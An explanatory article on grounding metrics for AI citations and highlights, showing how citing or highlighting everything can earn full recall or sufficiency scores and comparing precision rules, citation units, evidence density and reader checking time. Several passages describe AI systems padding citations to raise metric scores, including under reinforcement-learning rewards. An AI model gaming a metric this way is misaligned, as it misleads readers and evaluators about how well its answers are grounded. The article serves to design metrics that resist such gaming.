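# Over-inclusive citations and highlights in AI grounding metrics, and how to score against them

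## What grounding metrics check, and how citing everything satisfies them

A grounding metric scores how well an AI system's output is supported by the sources or inputs the system points to, usually with citations or highlights. A citation links a statement in an answer to a source or part of one, most often through a bracketed number at the end of a sentence. A highlight is a part of the model's input, such as words in a review or pixels in a scan, that the system marks as the basis of its output.

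Citations come mostly from systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These systems retrieve passages from the web or a document collection, and a language model then writes an answer from them, citing the passages each sentence is based on. The citations are meant to let readers check the answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, borrow the term "verifiability" from Wikipedia to mean that sources should fully support every statement about the outside world, and every citation should support the statement it accompanies. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, add that a model that has to cite may stay closer to its sources and so invent less.

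Highlights, by contrast, are meant to show what a model relied on. In an example from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), a beer review gets a negative label for the beer's appearance, and the method highlights "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". Someone who has to act on a model's output, in medicine for instance, can use such highlights to see whether the output rests on sensible grounds.

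Citations and highlights are over-inclusive when they contain much more than the output needs, and vacuous when they rule out almost nothing, as when an answer cites every source that the search returned. The reader must then find the evidence unaided, which is hard even with ordinary citations. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed 203 people about checking citations in scholarly papers and found that 63.1% struggled to locate the exact supporting passage and 47.3% found the checking mentally demanding. Some widely used grounding metrics nevertheless give vacuous citations and highlights full marks.

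### Support and use

Researchers use "attribution" in two senses when they link an output to a source. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named both in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports the output. A contributive attribution identifies a source that influenced the model in producing the output. Worledge and colleagues had training data in mind for the contributive kind, and Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to passages in the model's context in *ContextCite*.

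A source can support a sentence without the model having used it, and the reverse can also happen. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that when a model misreads a fact in a retrieved article and writes a false sentence, a search for supporting sources may find nothing, although the misread passage produced the sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite case, in which a model that already has the capital of Germany in its weights answers "Berlin" and then attaches a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, and it looks exactly as it would if the model had taken the answer from the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and in their experiment it affected up to 57% of citations.

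Khan and Bhuyan (2026) report a more tightly controlled measurement in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They had a small open model answer questions from five passages, with one citation per sentence. They then copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. After the four words were added to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available. Citations moved in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of the cited sentences on two Wikipedia-based question sets, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set built from web pages. The test detects only citations that a planted phrase can move, so a citation that doesn't move may still point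 to a passage the model did not use.

To test whether a source supports a statement, a judge compares the cited text with the statement. To test whether the model used the source, an experimenter removes it and measures how much less probable the statement becomes. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) notes that the model's prior knowledge can mask this effect, since the model may give the same answer without the source even if it used the source the first time.

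A reader who wants to verify an answer needs sources that support it, so Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, expect a model to cite the relevant documents even for facts it could have produced from memory. Citation metrics mostly measure whether the cited sources support the answer, and highlight metrics mostly measure whether the model used the highlighted text, but citing or highlighting too much can make both unreliable.

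### The basic scores

To score citations, an evaluator first splits the answer into statements. A statement is the piece of an answer, usually a sentence, whose support the evaluator judges. Three numbers then describe the citations:

- Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to, under a stated rule. The rules differ in how they treat partial support and redundant sources.
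- Citation F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only if both are high.

Liu and colleagues had human judges count a statement as fully supported if an ordinary listener would accept "According to the cited webpages, [statement]." Gao and colleagues automated this judgement with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another. They joined all the passages cited for a statement into one text and recorded a 1 if the model predicted that this text implied the statement and a 0 otherwise.

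These scores are now widely used. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber) reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found 300 different metrics. Recall and precision judged by entailment each appeared in 33 of the papers, but the F1 score that combines them appeared in only 16. Another 11 papers used Auto-AIS, which estimates the proportion of an answer's sentences that can be traced to a source and does not count surplus sources.

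A set of cited or highlighted material is sufficient if the output survives when only that material is kept, and necessary if the output is lost when that material is removed. For a citation, the output survives if the remaining text still supports the statement. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any part of it would make it insufficient.

### Why more material never hurts

Citation recall tests whether the cited passages are sufficient to support a sentence, so a system cannot fail it by citing more. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when others are added. If passage 3 supports a sentence, so do passages 3 and 7 together, and so do all ten retrieved passages. Citing everything therefore achieves the highest recall that the retrieved passages allow, even if the system cannot identify which passage holds the evidence. The usual sufficiency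 score for highlights, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* traces to DeYoung and colleagues, has a similar weakness. It is the model's score for its prediction on the full input minus its score on the highlighted part alone, and lower is better. Highlighting the whole input makes the difference zero, which indicates no loss.

The argument holds exactly for logical entailment but only approximately for the judges that evaluators use. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) tested an entailment model trained on single-sentence premises and found that its performance fell sharply once the premise passed about 150 words. A model trained on longer passages declined much less. With a weak judge, a system that cites everything may therefore lose some recall because the judge misses evidence in a long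 text. This is poor protection against over-citation, because it also penalises statements that need several passages and shrinks as judges improve. Highlight scores don't always improve as the highlight grows either, since adding words can lower the model's confidence. A partial highlight can score below zero if the omitted words counted against the prediction, but highlighting the whole input always scores zero.

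When Liu and colleagues defined their scores, they noted that a response that "cites every webpage on the Internet" for each statement would have high citation recall but low citation precision, since most of those pages are irrelevant to the statement. They rely on precision to guard against this problem.

Not every grounding metric has that safeguard. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a commercial service that takes an answer and up to 200 reference texts, called facts, and returns a support score between 0 and 1. The score is roughly the fraction of claims in the answer that at least one fact supports. In the documentation's example, an answer that correctly names the director and release year of *Titanic* scores 0.99, and one that wrongly adds Brad Pitt to the cast scores 0.54. The score is useful for catching invented claims, but it is a form of recall, so supplying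 irrelevant facts alongside the relevant ones should not, in principle, lower it. The service also returns citations for each claim, with an adjustable threshold for how strong they must be, but the support score does not measure how selective they are.

### A worked example

Consider an answer with five statements, written from ten retrieved passages of 100 words each. Each statement has exactly two supporting passages, and either one is enough on its own.

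A careful system attaches one citation to each of its five statements, and four of the citations fully support their statements. Recall, the share of statements fully supported by their citations, is therefore 80%. Precision, the share of citations that support their statements, is also 80%, so F1 is 0.80.

A system that cites everything attaches all ten passages to each of the five statements, for 50 citations. Each statement's ten citations include the two that support it, so recall is 100%. But 2 × 5 = 10 of the 50 citations support their statements, so precision is 20%. F1 is 2 × 0.2 × 1.0 / 1.2, or 0.33.

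| System | Citations | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Cite everything | 50 | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |

A metric that reports recall alone ranks the cite-everything system first, although the careful system is better for the reader. To check a statement from the careful system, the reader opens one 100-word passage, which contains the evidence four times out of five. If the evidence is missing, the reader finds that out after the same 100 words. The cite-everything system cites 1,000 words per statement. Reading its passages in random order, the reader would reach a supporting one after 11/3, or about 3.7, passages on average. The reader would have to do the same searching with a list of the ten search results and no citations.

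Citing everything and citing nothing are both trivial strategies, meaning rules that ignore the content. Such strategies are good tests of a metric because it is clear in advance that they deserve a low score.

### Forms of over-inclusion

The most visible form of over-inclusion is citing too many sources per statement, though redundancy alone does not count as over-inclusion. In the example, a system that cited both supporting passages for each statement would give the reader a second source with little extra reading. Gao and colleagues deliberately do not require a minimal set of citations, since readers may welcome several sources for something like medical advice. Extra citations become a problem when they hide the evidence. Buchmann and Gurevych guard against this by counting only the first *k* citations, so a system gains nothing from adding more beyond that limit.

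A system can also cite too much text at once. Suppose the ten passages were a single document of 1,000 words, and a system cited that document once for each statement. All five statements would have full support and all five citations would be correct, so recall and precision would both be 100% and F1 would be 1.00. The system would beat the careful one on every score while leaving the reader with the same 1,000 words to search. Precision counts citations, so it does not penalize surplus text inside a citation. Long citations are common. Of the studies that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, 43% cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs and 12% cite sentences. Gao and colleagues chose 100-word passages partly because people can check them more easily than the whole web pages that commercial systems cited at the time. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) gives the same reason for the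 field's move to short citations, though it does not measure the benefit to readers directly.

The most over-inclusive highlight marks the whole input. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* notes that the whole input trivially satisfies the sufficiency condition, and therefore adds a compactness condition that limits how many words a highlight may contain and how scattered they may be. A necessity test could not replace the compactness condition. The whole input would pass that test too, because removing it leaves the model with nothing to base its prediction on.

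None of these forms requires an intention to cheat. If a developer tries several prompts and keeps the one with the best recall, prompts that produce more citations have an advantage. Gao and colleagues tried a mild version of this selection by sampling four answers per question and keeping the one with the highest citation recall. On one of their question sets, average recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8% and precision rose from 72.5% to 81.6%, so the selected answers there had better citations rather than more padding. But their set-up allowed at most three citations per statement, which limited how much padding was possible.

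Training applies the same pressure over many more rounds. *DR Tulu* (2025) is a model trained by reinforcement learning to research questions and write cited reports. Its reward includes a judge's rating of whether all the snippets cited for a claim, joined together, support it. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also includes a citation F1 in its reward.

Systems can also cite too little. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that some claims could be traced to search results that the answers did not cite. Buchmann and Gurevych found that the 18 models they tested tended to cite too few documents when a question required combining several. A penalty on the number of citations would make this problem worse if set too high.

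## Choosing how much text one citation may point to

In the running example, citing the 1,000-word document once per statement gives an F1 of 1.00, while citing the same text as ten separate passages gives 0.33. The scores differ only because of the unit, the stretch of text that counts as one citation.

An evaluator can remove the difference by dividing all cited text into the same units before scoring. Suppose that each 100-word passage has five sentences of 20 words, and that one sentence in each of the two supporting passages holds the evidence. Citing the whole document for a statement then gives these results:

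| Unit counted | Units cited | Units that support the statement | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 100-word passage | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 20-word sentence | 50 | 2 | 4% |

Recall is 100% in every row, since the cited text contains the evidence however the evaluator divides it.

Real systems show the same gap. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) scored citations both by document and by exact span. Without the paper's method, a Qwen model often cited the right document but almost never the right part of it, with a document-level F1 of 58.08 and span-level performance of 6.18. The method lowered the document-level score to 49.25 and raised the span-level score to 24.23.

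The size of the unit can also change which model ranks best. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* divided documents into chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. A chunk counted as correct if anything in it was relevant. Among statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, the precision of the open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 0.31 with two-sentence chunks to 0.85 with 16-sentence chunks. The model's F1 ranking among four models rose from last to first between the same two chunk sizes.

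Part of this improvement is probably real. Models often find the right region of a document but miss its exact boundaries, and a larger chunk gives them the context they need. Larger chunks do not automatically inflate recall, and it also peaked before the largest available size in 15 of 16 combinations of model and citation volume. But the precision rule gives a 16-sentence chunk full credit for one relevant sentence, so some of the rise in precision comes from the scoring. A developer who picks the chunk size with the highest F1 may therefore be picking the one that lets the most surplus text go unpenalized.

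### Pages, passages, sentences and spans

**Whole pages** are the easiest unit to provide, because a link is enough, and they keep all the context. They also hide the most surplus text, because precision at this level measures only whether the system chose a relevant source. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin noted in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) that Perplexity, SearchGPT and YouChat cited entire sources at the time, while Google's Gemini pointed readers to specific sentences.

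**Fixed passages** limit the surplus text in a citation. With the 100-word passages of Gao and colleagues, a correct citation can include at most 100 unneeded words. Short passages also let more sources fit into a model's limited context, but their boundaries don't follow the structure of the text. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tried chunks of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that they often cut sentences in two. Because the evidence could lie at the cut, its method joined each cited chunk to its neighbours before looking for the supporting sentences.

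**Sentences** leave little room for irrelevant text, but one sentence is often not enough evidence. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* gives an example in which a model cites the sentence that names Alberic III but misses the nearby sentences that state the relationship in question. Zhang and colleagues also found that their automatic judge gave lower scores than people did because cited snippets contained unclear references such as "he/she" and "our method".

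Models that must cite single sentences may also cite many of them. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, statements with 8 to 15 cited sentences had about nine on average, and only 30–39% of those were relevant. A reader would have to find nine sentences scattered through the document and discard most of them. The best chunk size also varied with the task. When Llama-70B cited 16 to 31 sentences, the best size was 16 sentences for summaries of government reports and four for questions that combine facts from several articles.

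Some systems cite ranges of sentences, such as sentences 6 to 8. This suits evidence of varying length, but it lets the system choose how much text each citation covers. A range that covers the whole document again counts as one citation with full precision.

**Character spans** can start and end anywhere, so they can exclude nearly all surplus text, but they can also exclude context that the statement needs. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) had a model select spans first and then write each sentence from them, and compared this with a method that cites whole documents. Human judges found 79.9% of summary sentences fully supported by their spans, against 89.3% with whole documents. For answers to questions, support rose from 87.6% with whole documents to 94.4% with spans. About 42% of the 109 sentences that the judges marked unsupported had partial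 support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the span or the next one. An interface can recover much of this context by showing the span inside its paragraph, while the metric still scores only the span.

### Sentences with several claims

A metric also needs a unit for the statement being cited. Most use the sentence, but a sentence can make several claims, and a row of citations at its end does not show which source supports which claim. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives the example of a sentence with three citations saying that cups can be made of glass or plastic. If all three come at the end, the reader can't tell which material each source covers, but putting the first after "glass" and the other two after "plastic" makes this clear.

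To score such sentences, *ALiiCE* builds a dependency tree, a diagram of the grammatical links between words. For each group of citations, it removes the branches that belong to the other claims. The example becomes "Cups can be made of glass" and "Cups can be made of plastic", and each claim gets its own recall and precision.

This can correct unfair penalties. Suppose that source 1 supports only the claim about glass, while source 2, cited for the claim about plastic, supports both. Source 1 looks redundant when judged against the whole sentence, because it cannot support the sentence alone and source 2 can. But it is a correct citation when judged against the glass claim only.

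The method separates claims only where the citations are already separate, so it does not help when all the citations come at the end of the sentence. *ALiiCE* therefore also measures how spread out the citations are. It expresses each citation's position as a fraction of the sentence's length, divides the standard deviation of the positions by their mean, and averages the result over sentences. A sentence with citations halfway through and at the end has positions 0.5 and 1, so it scores 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. If all its citations are at the end, it scores 0.

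GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored between 0.10 and 0.15 on this measure. Llama-3-8B scored between 0.44 and 0.61 but had lower citation recall and precision on both question sets. The measure is best used to describe style, since a system could raise its score by placing citations at random.

*LAQuer* (2025) lets the reader select part of an answer and get evidence for that part alone. This greatly shortens the attributed text, but an evaluator must then decide which selections to test.

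### Citation length

Zhang and colleagues introduced the LongBench-Cite benchmark with LongCite. It tests answers to questions about long documents in English and Chinese. Alongside F1, it reports citation length, the average number of tokens in a cited snippet. Zhang and colleagues included citation length partly to expose systems that raise their F1 by citing the whole context for every statement.

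| System | Year of result | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 65.6 | 220 |
| GLM-4 | 2024 | 65.4 | 169 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 | 67.2 | 132 |
| LongCite-9B | 2024 | 69.2 | 91 |
| LongCite-8B | 2024 | 72.0 | 85 |
| Claude Citations | 2025 | 81.3 | 88.8 |

Zhang and colleagues trained the two small LongCite models to cite specific sentences. In the 2024 results, these models had the highest F1 and the shortest citations. The three commercial models could also have cited single sentences, but their citations were on average longer than a 128-token chunk. GPT-4o's citations covered about six sentences each.

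Models with shorter citations did not always have a higher F1. On summaries of government reports, GLM-4 had an F1 of 87.1 with 188 tokens per citation, while LongCite-9B had 68.2 with 86. Zhang and colleagues wrote that coarse citations gave the commercial models "unfair advantages" in recall and precision. Reporting citation length reveals this advantage but does not correct the F1 for it.

The 2025 result comes from *SelfCite*, in which Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an Anthropic interface that returns citations with Claude's answers. The interface had the highest F1 of any system they tested, ahead of the 79.1 that their own training method reached with a much smaller model. At first, the interface did not split Chinese text properly and cited about 800 tokens at a time. The score in the table comes from a run in which Chuang and colleagues split the documents into sentences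 themselves. An evaluation of such a service should therefore record who divided the text and how.

Newer models still differ widely in citation precision. *ResearchQA* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, on questions about scientific papers. Nearly all the ratings of answer quality were close to the maximum, but citation precision ranged from 0.491 to 0.776. *ResearchQA* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 found the right answers but over-cited.

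Citation length can also miss over-citation, because it is an average per citation. In the running example, the careful system and the cite-everything system both cite 100 words at a time, so they have the same citation length. Cited words per statement is a better measure. It is 100 for the careful system and 1,000 for both the cite-everything system and the one that cites the whole document. Slobodkin and colleagues report length this way, as the number of cited tokens per output sentence.

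### Evidence density

Length alone does not show whether the cited text is useful, because a sentence that summarizes three pages may need a long citation. Evidence density accounts for this by dividing the number of supporting words by the number of cited words.

In the running example, each supporting passage contains one 20-word sentence of evidence. Four of the careful system's five citations are correct, and the five total 500 words, so its evidence density is 80 / 500, or 16%. Citing the whole document gives 40 supporting words out of 1,000 for each statement, or 4%.

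| System | F1 | Cited words per statement | Evidence density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | 100 | 16% |
| Cite everything, as ten passages | 0.33 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Cite everything, as one document | 1.00 | 1,000 | 4% |

The last two systems now score the same because density does not depend on how the cited text is divided. It also does not penalize a useful second source. Citing both supporting passages for a statement gives 40 / 200, or 20%, the same as citing one.

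An evaluator still has to identify the supporting words, and a prompt in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) could be used for this. A model receives a statement and numbered documents, judges whether each document supports the statement fully, partially or not at all, and copies the smallest set of passages that support it. A program then rejects any passage that does not appear word for word in its document. This check catches invented evidence, but the model can still copy too much or choose the wrong words. The evaluator should therefore compare a sample with human markings. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses human markings directly and calculates an F1 from the overlap between cited and marked words.

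The evaluator should also count the context needed to understand a supporting sentence as evidence. If the sentence is "he resigned in May", for example, the metric shouldn't penalize a system for also citing the words that identify "he". The evaluator should measure recall alongside density, because a system could score 100% on density by citing a single relevant word that doesn't support anything.

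### How long readers take to check

Shorter citations save readers time, but less than the reduction in text would suggest. Slobodkin and colleagues timed annotators as they checked whether the cited text supported an output. For summaries, citing spans instead of whole documents made the cited text about 11 times shorter and cut the average time by 53%, from 47 seconds to 22. For answers to questions, the cited text was about 45 times shorter, and the time fell by 41%, from 59 seconds to 35. The two methods also produced different outputs, so the wording may account for some of the difference in time. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin found that people took up to three times as long to verify citations when answers reworded their sources more freely.

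In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) held the answers constant. They asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Each person saw the full article, three retrieved paragraphs, or an AI-written explanation.

| Material shown | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
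| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The overall differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people did somewhat better with the full text than with the paragraphs, but that difference was also not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People were fastest with the AI explanation, but they accepted too many answers and missed more of the errors.

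Other studies also suggest that speed is a poor target by itself. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the supporting facts cut checking time by nearly 25%, to 47.26 seconds. But people using the highlights judged only 54.83% of cases correctly when the model was wrong, compared with 84.48% when it was right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people took 2.53 minutes to check a claim against ten Wikipedia paragraphs, a task close to that facing a reader of the cite-everything system. With a ChatGPT explanation instead, they took 1.01 minutes.

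There is therefore fairly good evidence for preferring short passages or spans to whole documents, but it does not show whether sentences are better than passages. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* calls this an open question and recommends measuring both how often readers succeed and how long they take. Its annotators felt that they often had to read beyond the citation when chunks were one or two sentences long, and that their main work was finding the relevant part when chunks had 16 or more. Until someone measures this, a metric can let systems cite short passages and count the unneeded words in them.

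## Judging whether each citation belongs

In the running example, each passage either supported the whole statement or was irrelevant to it. Real citations often support only part of a statement, so a precision rule must specify whether such a citation counts, and whether it still counts when another citation covers the same part. The two main rules differ enough that one can give an answer 100% precision while the other gives it 0%.

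### Two precision rules

Liu and colleagues ask human judges whether each citation gives its statement full, partial or no support. If a statement has several citations, the judges also decide whether all of them together support it fully. A citation counts as correct in either of two situations:

1. It fully supports the statement by itself.
2. It partly supports the statement, the citations together fully support it, and no single citation does.

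The second condition protects answers that combine sources. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source for each benefit. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count.

Gao and colleagues designed their rule for a benchmark called ALCE, which scores citations automatically. Their entailment model answers only yes or no, so it can't identify partial support. Instead, the rule checks whether the other citations are enough without the one in question:

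1. Join all the passages cited for a statement. If together they do not support it, each of its citations scores 0.
2. Otherwise, test each citation alone. If it supports the statement, it scores 1.
3. For each citation that fails alone, join the others and test them without it. If they still support the statement, the citation is "irrelevant" and scores 0. If they do not, it scores 1.

Let φ(C, s) be 1 if the passages in C together support statement s, and 0 otherwise. A citation c is irrelevant if φ({c}, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. Neither cycling citation is irrelevant, because removing either one leaves one benefit unsupported.

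Under both rules, a partly supporting citation scores 0 if the statement isn't fully supported. If the cycling sentence also claimed a third benefit that neither source mentioned, both citations would score 0, although each would still help a reader check part of the sentence. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, object that a partial source may be the best one available. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) is much more lenient and counts a citation as supportive if it grounds at least one fact in the part of the answer it accompanies. This rewards useful partial evidence, but it also rewards a source that confirms only a minor detail.

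### Three cases

**Duplicated halves.** Suppose an answer says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and it cites four passages. A1 and A2 support only the first claim, and B1 and B2 support only the second. Under the rule of Liu and colleagues, precision is 100%, because each citation gives partial support, none gives full support alone, and the four together do. Under the ALCE rule, a citation is irrelevant if it isn't enough alone and the others are enough without it. That is true of all four, so precision is 0%.

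The score of zero comes from a flaw in leave-one-out testing, which removes one passage at a time. Each passage looks unnecessary because its duplicate remains, but removing all four would leave no evidence. An answer that cites only A1 and B1 has a precision of 100%. Adding A2 lowers it to 1/3, since only B1 is still necessary, and adding B2 as well lowers it to 0%.

Suppose instead that passage F states both benefits, and the answer cites it with A1 and B1, which each give only partial support. F counts under both rules. A1 and B1 fail the first rule because F gives full support alone, and they fail the ALCE rule because F is enough without them. Precision is 1/3 under both rules.

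If the answer cites twenty passages that each state both benefits, every citation supports the sentence on its own. Both rules give 100%, so the padding doesn't lower the score. Evidence density doesn't detect it either, because each duplicate contains as much evidence as the first passage. Cited words per statement does detect it, rising from 100 to 2,000 if each passage is 100 words long.

Both rules give the cite-everything system in the running example the 20% calculated earlier, because eight of its ten passages are irrelevant to each statement. They penalize padding with irrelevant passages but not with true duplicates.

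### The dispute over redundancy

Gao and colleagues allow extra sources because they can make a claim more credible. This reason is strongest when the sources are independent, since twenty websites that reprint the same press release add little more support than one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) addresses a related problem by instructing a language-model judge not to let repeated or copied passages outweigh conflicting evidence. A citation metric could group copies and count each group once, although reworded copies would be harder to find.

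Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* that ALCE still penalizes extra citations too heavily. They note that it may call two citations irrelevant merely because both contain the same information. This happens when the duplicates each support only half of the statement, but not when each supports all of it, since those pass the test alone. Under their rule, a citation is relevant if it supports the statement alone, or if it completes a group of other citations that could not support the statement without it. A1 completes B1, for instance, so all four citations in the first case count.

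The two rules differ in how they use minimal sets, which are sufficient sets that stop being sufficient if any citation is removed. If adding text never undoes support, Qian and colleagues' rule accepts a citation that belongs to at least one minimal set. The ALCE rule requires the citation to belong to every minimal set or to be a minimal set by itself. When each half is duplicated, there are four minimal sets, each pairing an A passage with a B passage. Every citation belongs to two of the four, so it passes Qian and colleagues' rule but fails the ALCE rule.

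The lenient rule should be implemented from its description in words, because the printed formula omits the condition that the other citations must not support the statement by themselves. Without that condition, an irrelevant passage counts as relevant whenever it appears beside a supporting one, because the two together still support the statement. The cite-everything system would then have a precision of 100% instead of 20%.

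The published scores are also hard to reconcile with the description. Any citation that ALCE accepts should pass the lenient rule too, so the lenient score should never be lower. On the question set ELI5, the lenient rule raised the precision of GPT-3.5-turbo from 24.87% to 47.24%, but on WebGLM-QA it lowered that of a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B from 82.98% to 77.80%. Perhaps the calculation left out the group containing all the other citations, in which case two citations that each supply half of a claim would both fail.

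The lenient rule also requires many more verdicts. For a statement with ten citations, an exhaustive check needs a verdict on each of the 1,023 possible groups, while ALCE needs at most 21 verdicts. Each additional verdict is another chance for the judge to accept a group by mistake, and a single mistake can make an irrelevant citation count.

A stricter alternative is to count only the citations in one minimal set. *AttriSwarm* (2026), which attributes answers to regions of document pages, tells its judge to keep complementary evidence and one item from each group of duplicates, and to name the minimal set. The last row below shows the precision from counting only the smallest such set.

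| Rule | Duplicated halves | One full source, two partial | Twenty full duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| ALCE | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Qian and colleagues, as described in words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share in the smallest minimal set | 50% | 33% | 5% |

The last rule is the only one that penalizes the twenty duplicates, but it also penalizes adding a single useful second source, which halves precision from 100% to 50%. Qian and colleagues conclude that the choice between concise and comprehensive citation depends on the setting, and they report scores under both ALCE's rule and their own. A metric can also use precision to measure only whether each citation bears on the statement, and penalize the amount of cited text separately.

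Xu and colleagues found that missing evidence and misleading citations were each more common than redundant citations in ordinary answers. Their annotators edited and rated the citations in 1,200 answers from two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3 models. The annotators left a citation as it was in 67.8% of their editing decisions, added missing evidence in 11.3%, deleted a misleading citation in 6.9% and deleted a redundant one in 4.5%. The guidelines treated a redundant citation as a smaller fault than a misleading one. A model trained to raise its citation score might well produce more redundant citations than these models did.

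### Scoring against a minimum evidence set

An evaluator who knows in advance which evidence an answer needs doesn't have to test every combination of citations. *Towards Verifiable Generation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark that specifies this evidence for 1,085 biographical questions. Models answer from a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as "Artemisia Gentileschi, place of birth, Rome", and cite the facts they use. Each question comes with a minimum knowledge set of 6.8 facts on average. Precision is the share of citations that match a fact in the set, and recall is the share of the set that the answer cites.

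These scores show over-citation. GPT-4 and LLaMA-7B had similar recall, at 43.6% and 41.1%, but GPT-4's precision was 36.0% and LLaMA-7B's was only 7.7%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4 writing shorter answers with fewer citations, while LLaMA wrote long answers with many.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum set is hard to define precisely unless the question is very specific, and that very specific questions tend to sound artificial. In a sample of 50 entries, annotators rated the sets' relevance at 0.84 out of 1 for specific questions and 0.73 for general ones. GPT-4's precision also fell from 36.0% to 30.8% when the questions were general. Some of its apparently excess citations may therefore have been to reasonable evidence that the set did not list.

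Text sources may also have several equally good minimum sets. In the running example, either of two passages fully supports each statement. If the answer key lists only one of them, a system that cites the other gets no credit. The key should list both as alternatives, and the evaluator should score the answer against whichever matches it best.

### The cost of citing too little

A rule that discourages extra citations can also discourage necessary ones. Buchmann and Gurevych describe a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If a model gives the right date but cites only the second document, the reader has to look elsewhere to confirm that Kinshasa is the capital.

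Buchmann and Gurevych call this citation failure, as distinct from response failure, in which the answer is wrong and no source could support it. Their main score is therefore the share of required documents that a model cites on questions it answered correctly. When one document was enough, nearly all the models with at least three billion parameters, from several companies, scored above 95%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require chains of two to four facts, GPT-5.2 scored 87.0% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 49.1%.

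When GPT-5.2 missed evidence on MuSiQue, it cited one document too few on average, and 88.8% of the scored citations were correct. Across models, they cited the document containing the final answer most reliably and often left out earlier links in the chain. Leave-one-out testing is useful here because each link is necessary and so passes the ALCE rule.

The score counts only the first *k* citations, where *k* is one more than the number of required documents. With two required documents among twenty, *k* is three, so a system that cites all twenty in random order would get credit for 3/20, or 15%, of the required evidence on average. But a system that lists the two required documents first and then adds the other eighteen still gets full marks. The score needs a separate penalty for the extra citations.

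Recall can also hide missing citations if the evaluator excludes some statements. Qian and colleagues exclude a statement from recall if it has no citation and the retrieved passages together do not support it. This rule is meant to avoid penalizing phrases like "Next, I will answer the question", but it also excludes invented facts that have no citation. Xu and colleagues first classify where each statement comes from and rate only those based on retrieved text, which made up 87.0% of their sample. This treats introductions and reasoning steps more fairly. It also excludes facts the model supplied from memory, so those need a separate check.

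### Errors by automated judges

All the automated rules above depend on support judgements, which entailment models and language models often get wrong. Gao and colleagues found that ALCE agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of judgements about whether a statement had full support, but on only 77.6% of judgements about whether a citation counted. The annotators agreed with ALCE on 66.1% of the citations it marked irrelevant.

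Part of that gap comes from the scoring rule rather than the entailment model. The annotators credited any citation that at least partly supported a fully supported statement. They would have given 100% in both the duplicated-halves case and the case with one full source and two partial ones. ALCE gives 0% and 33% respectively, even with a perfect entailment model.

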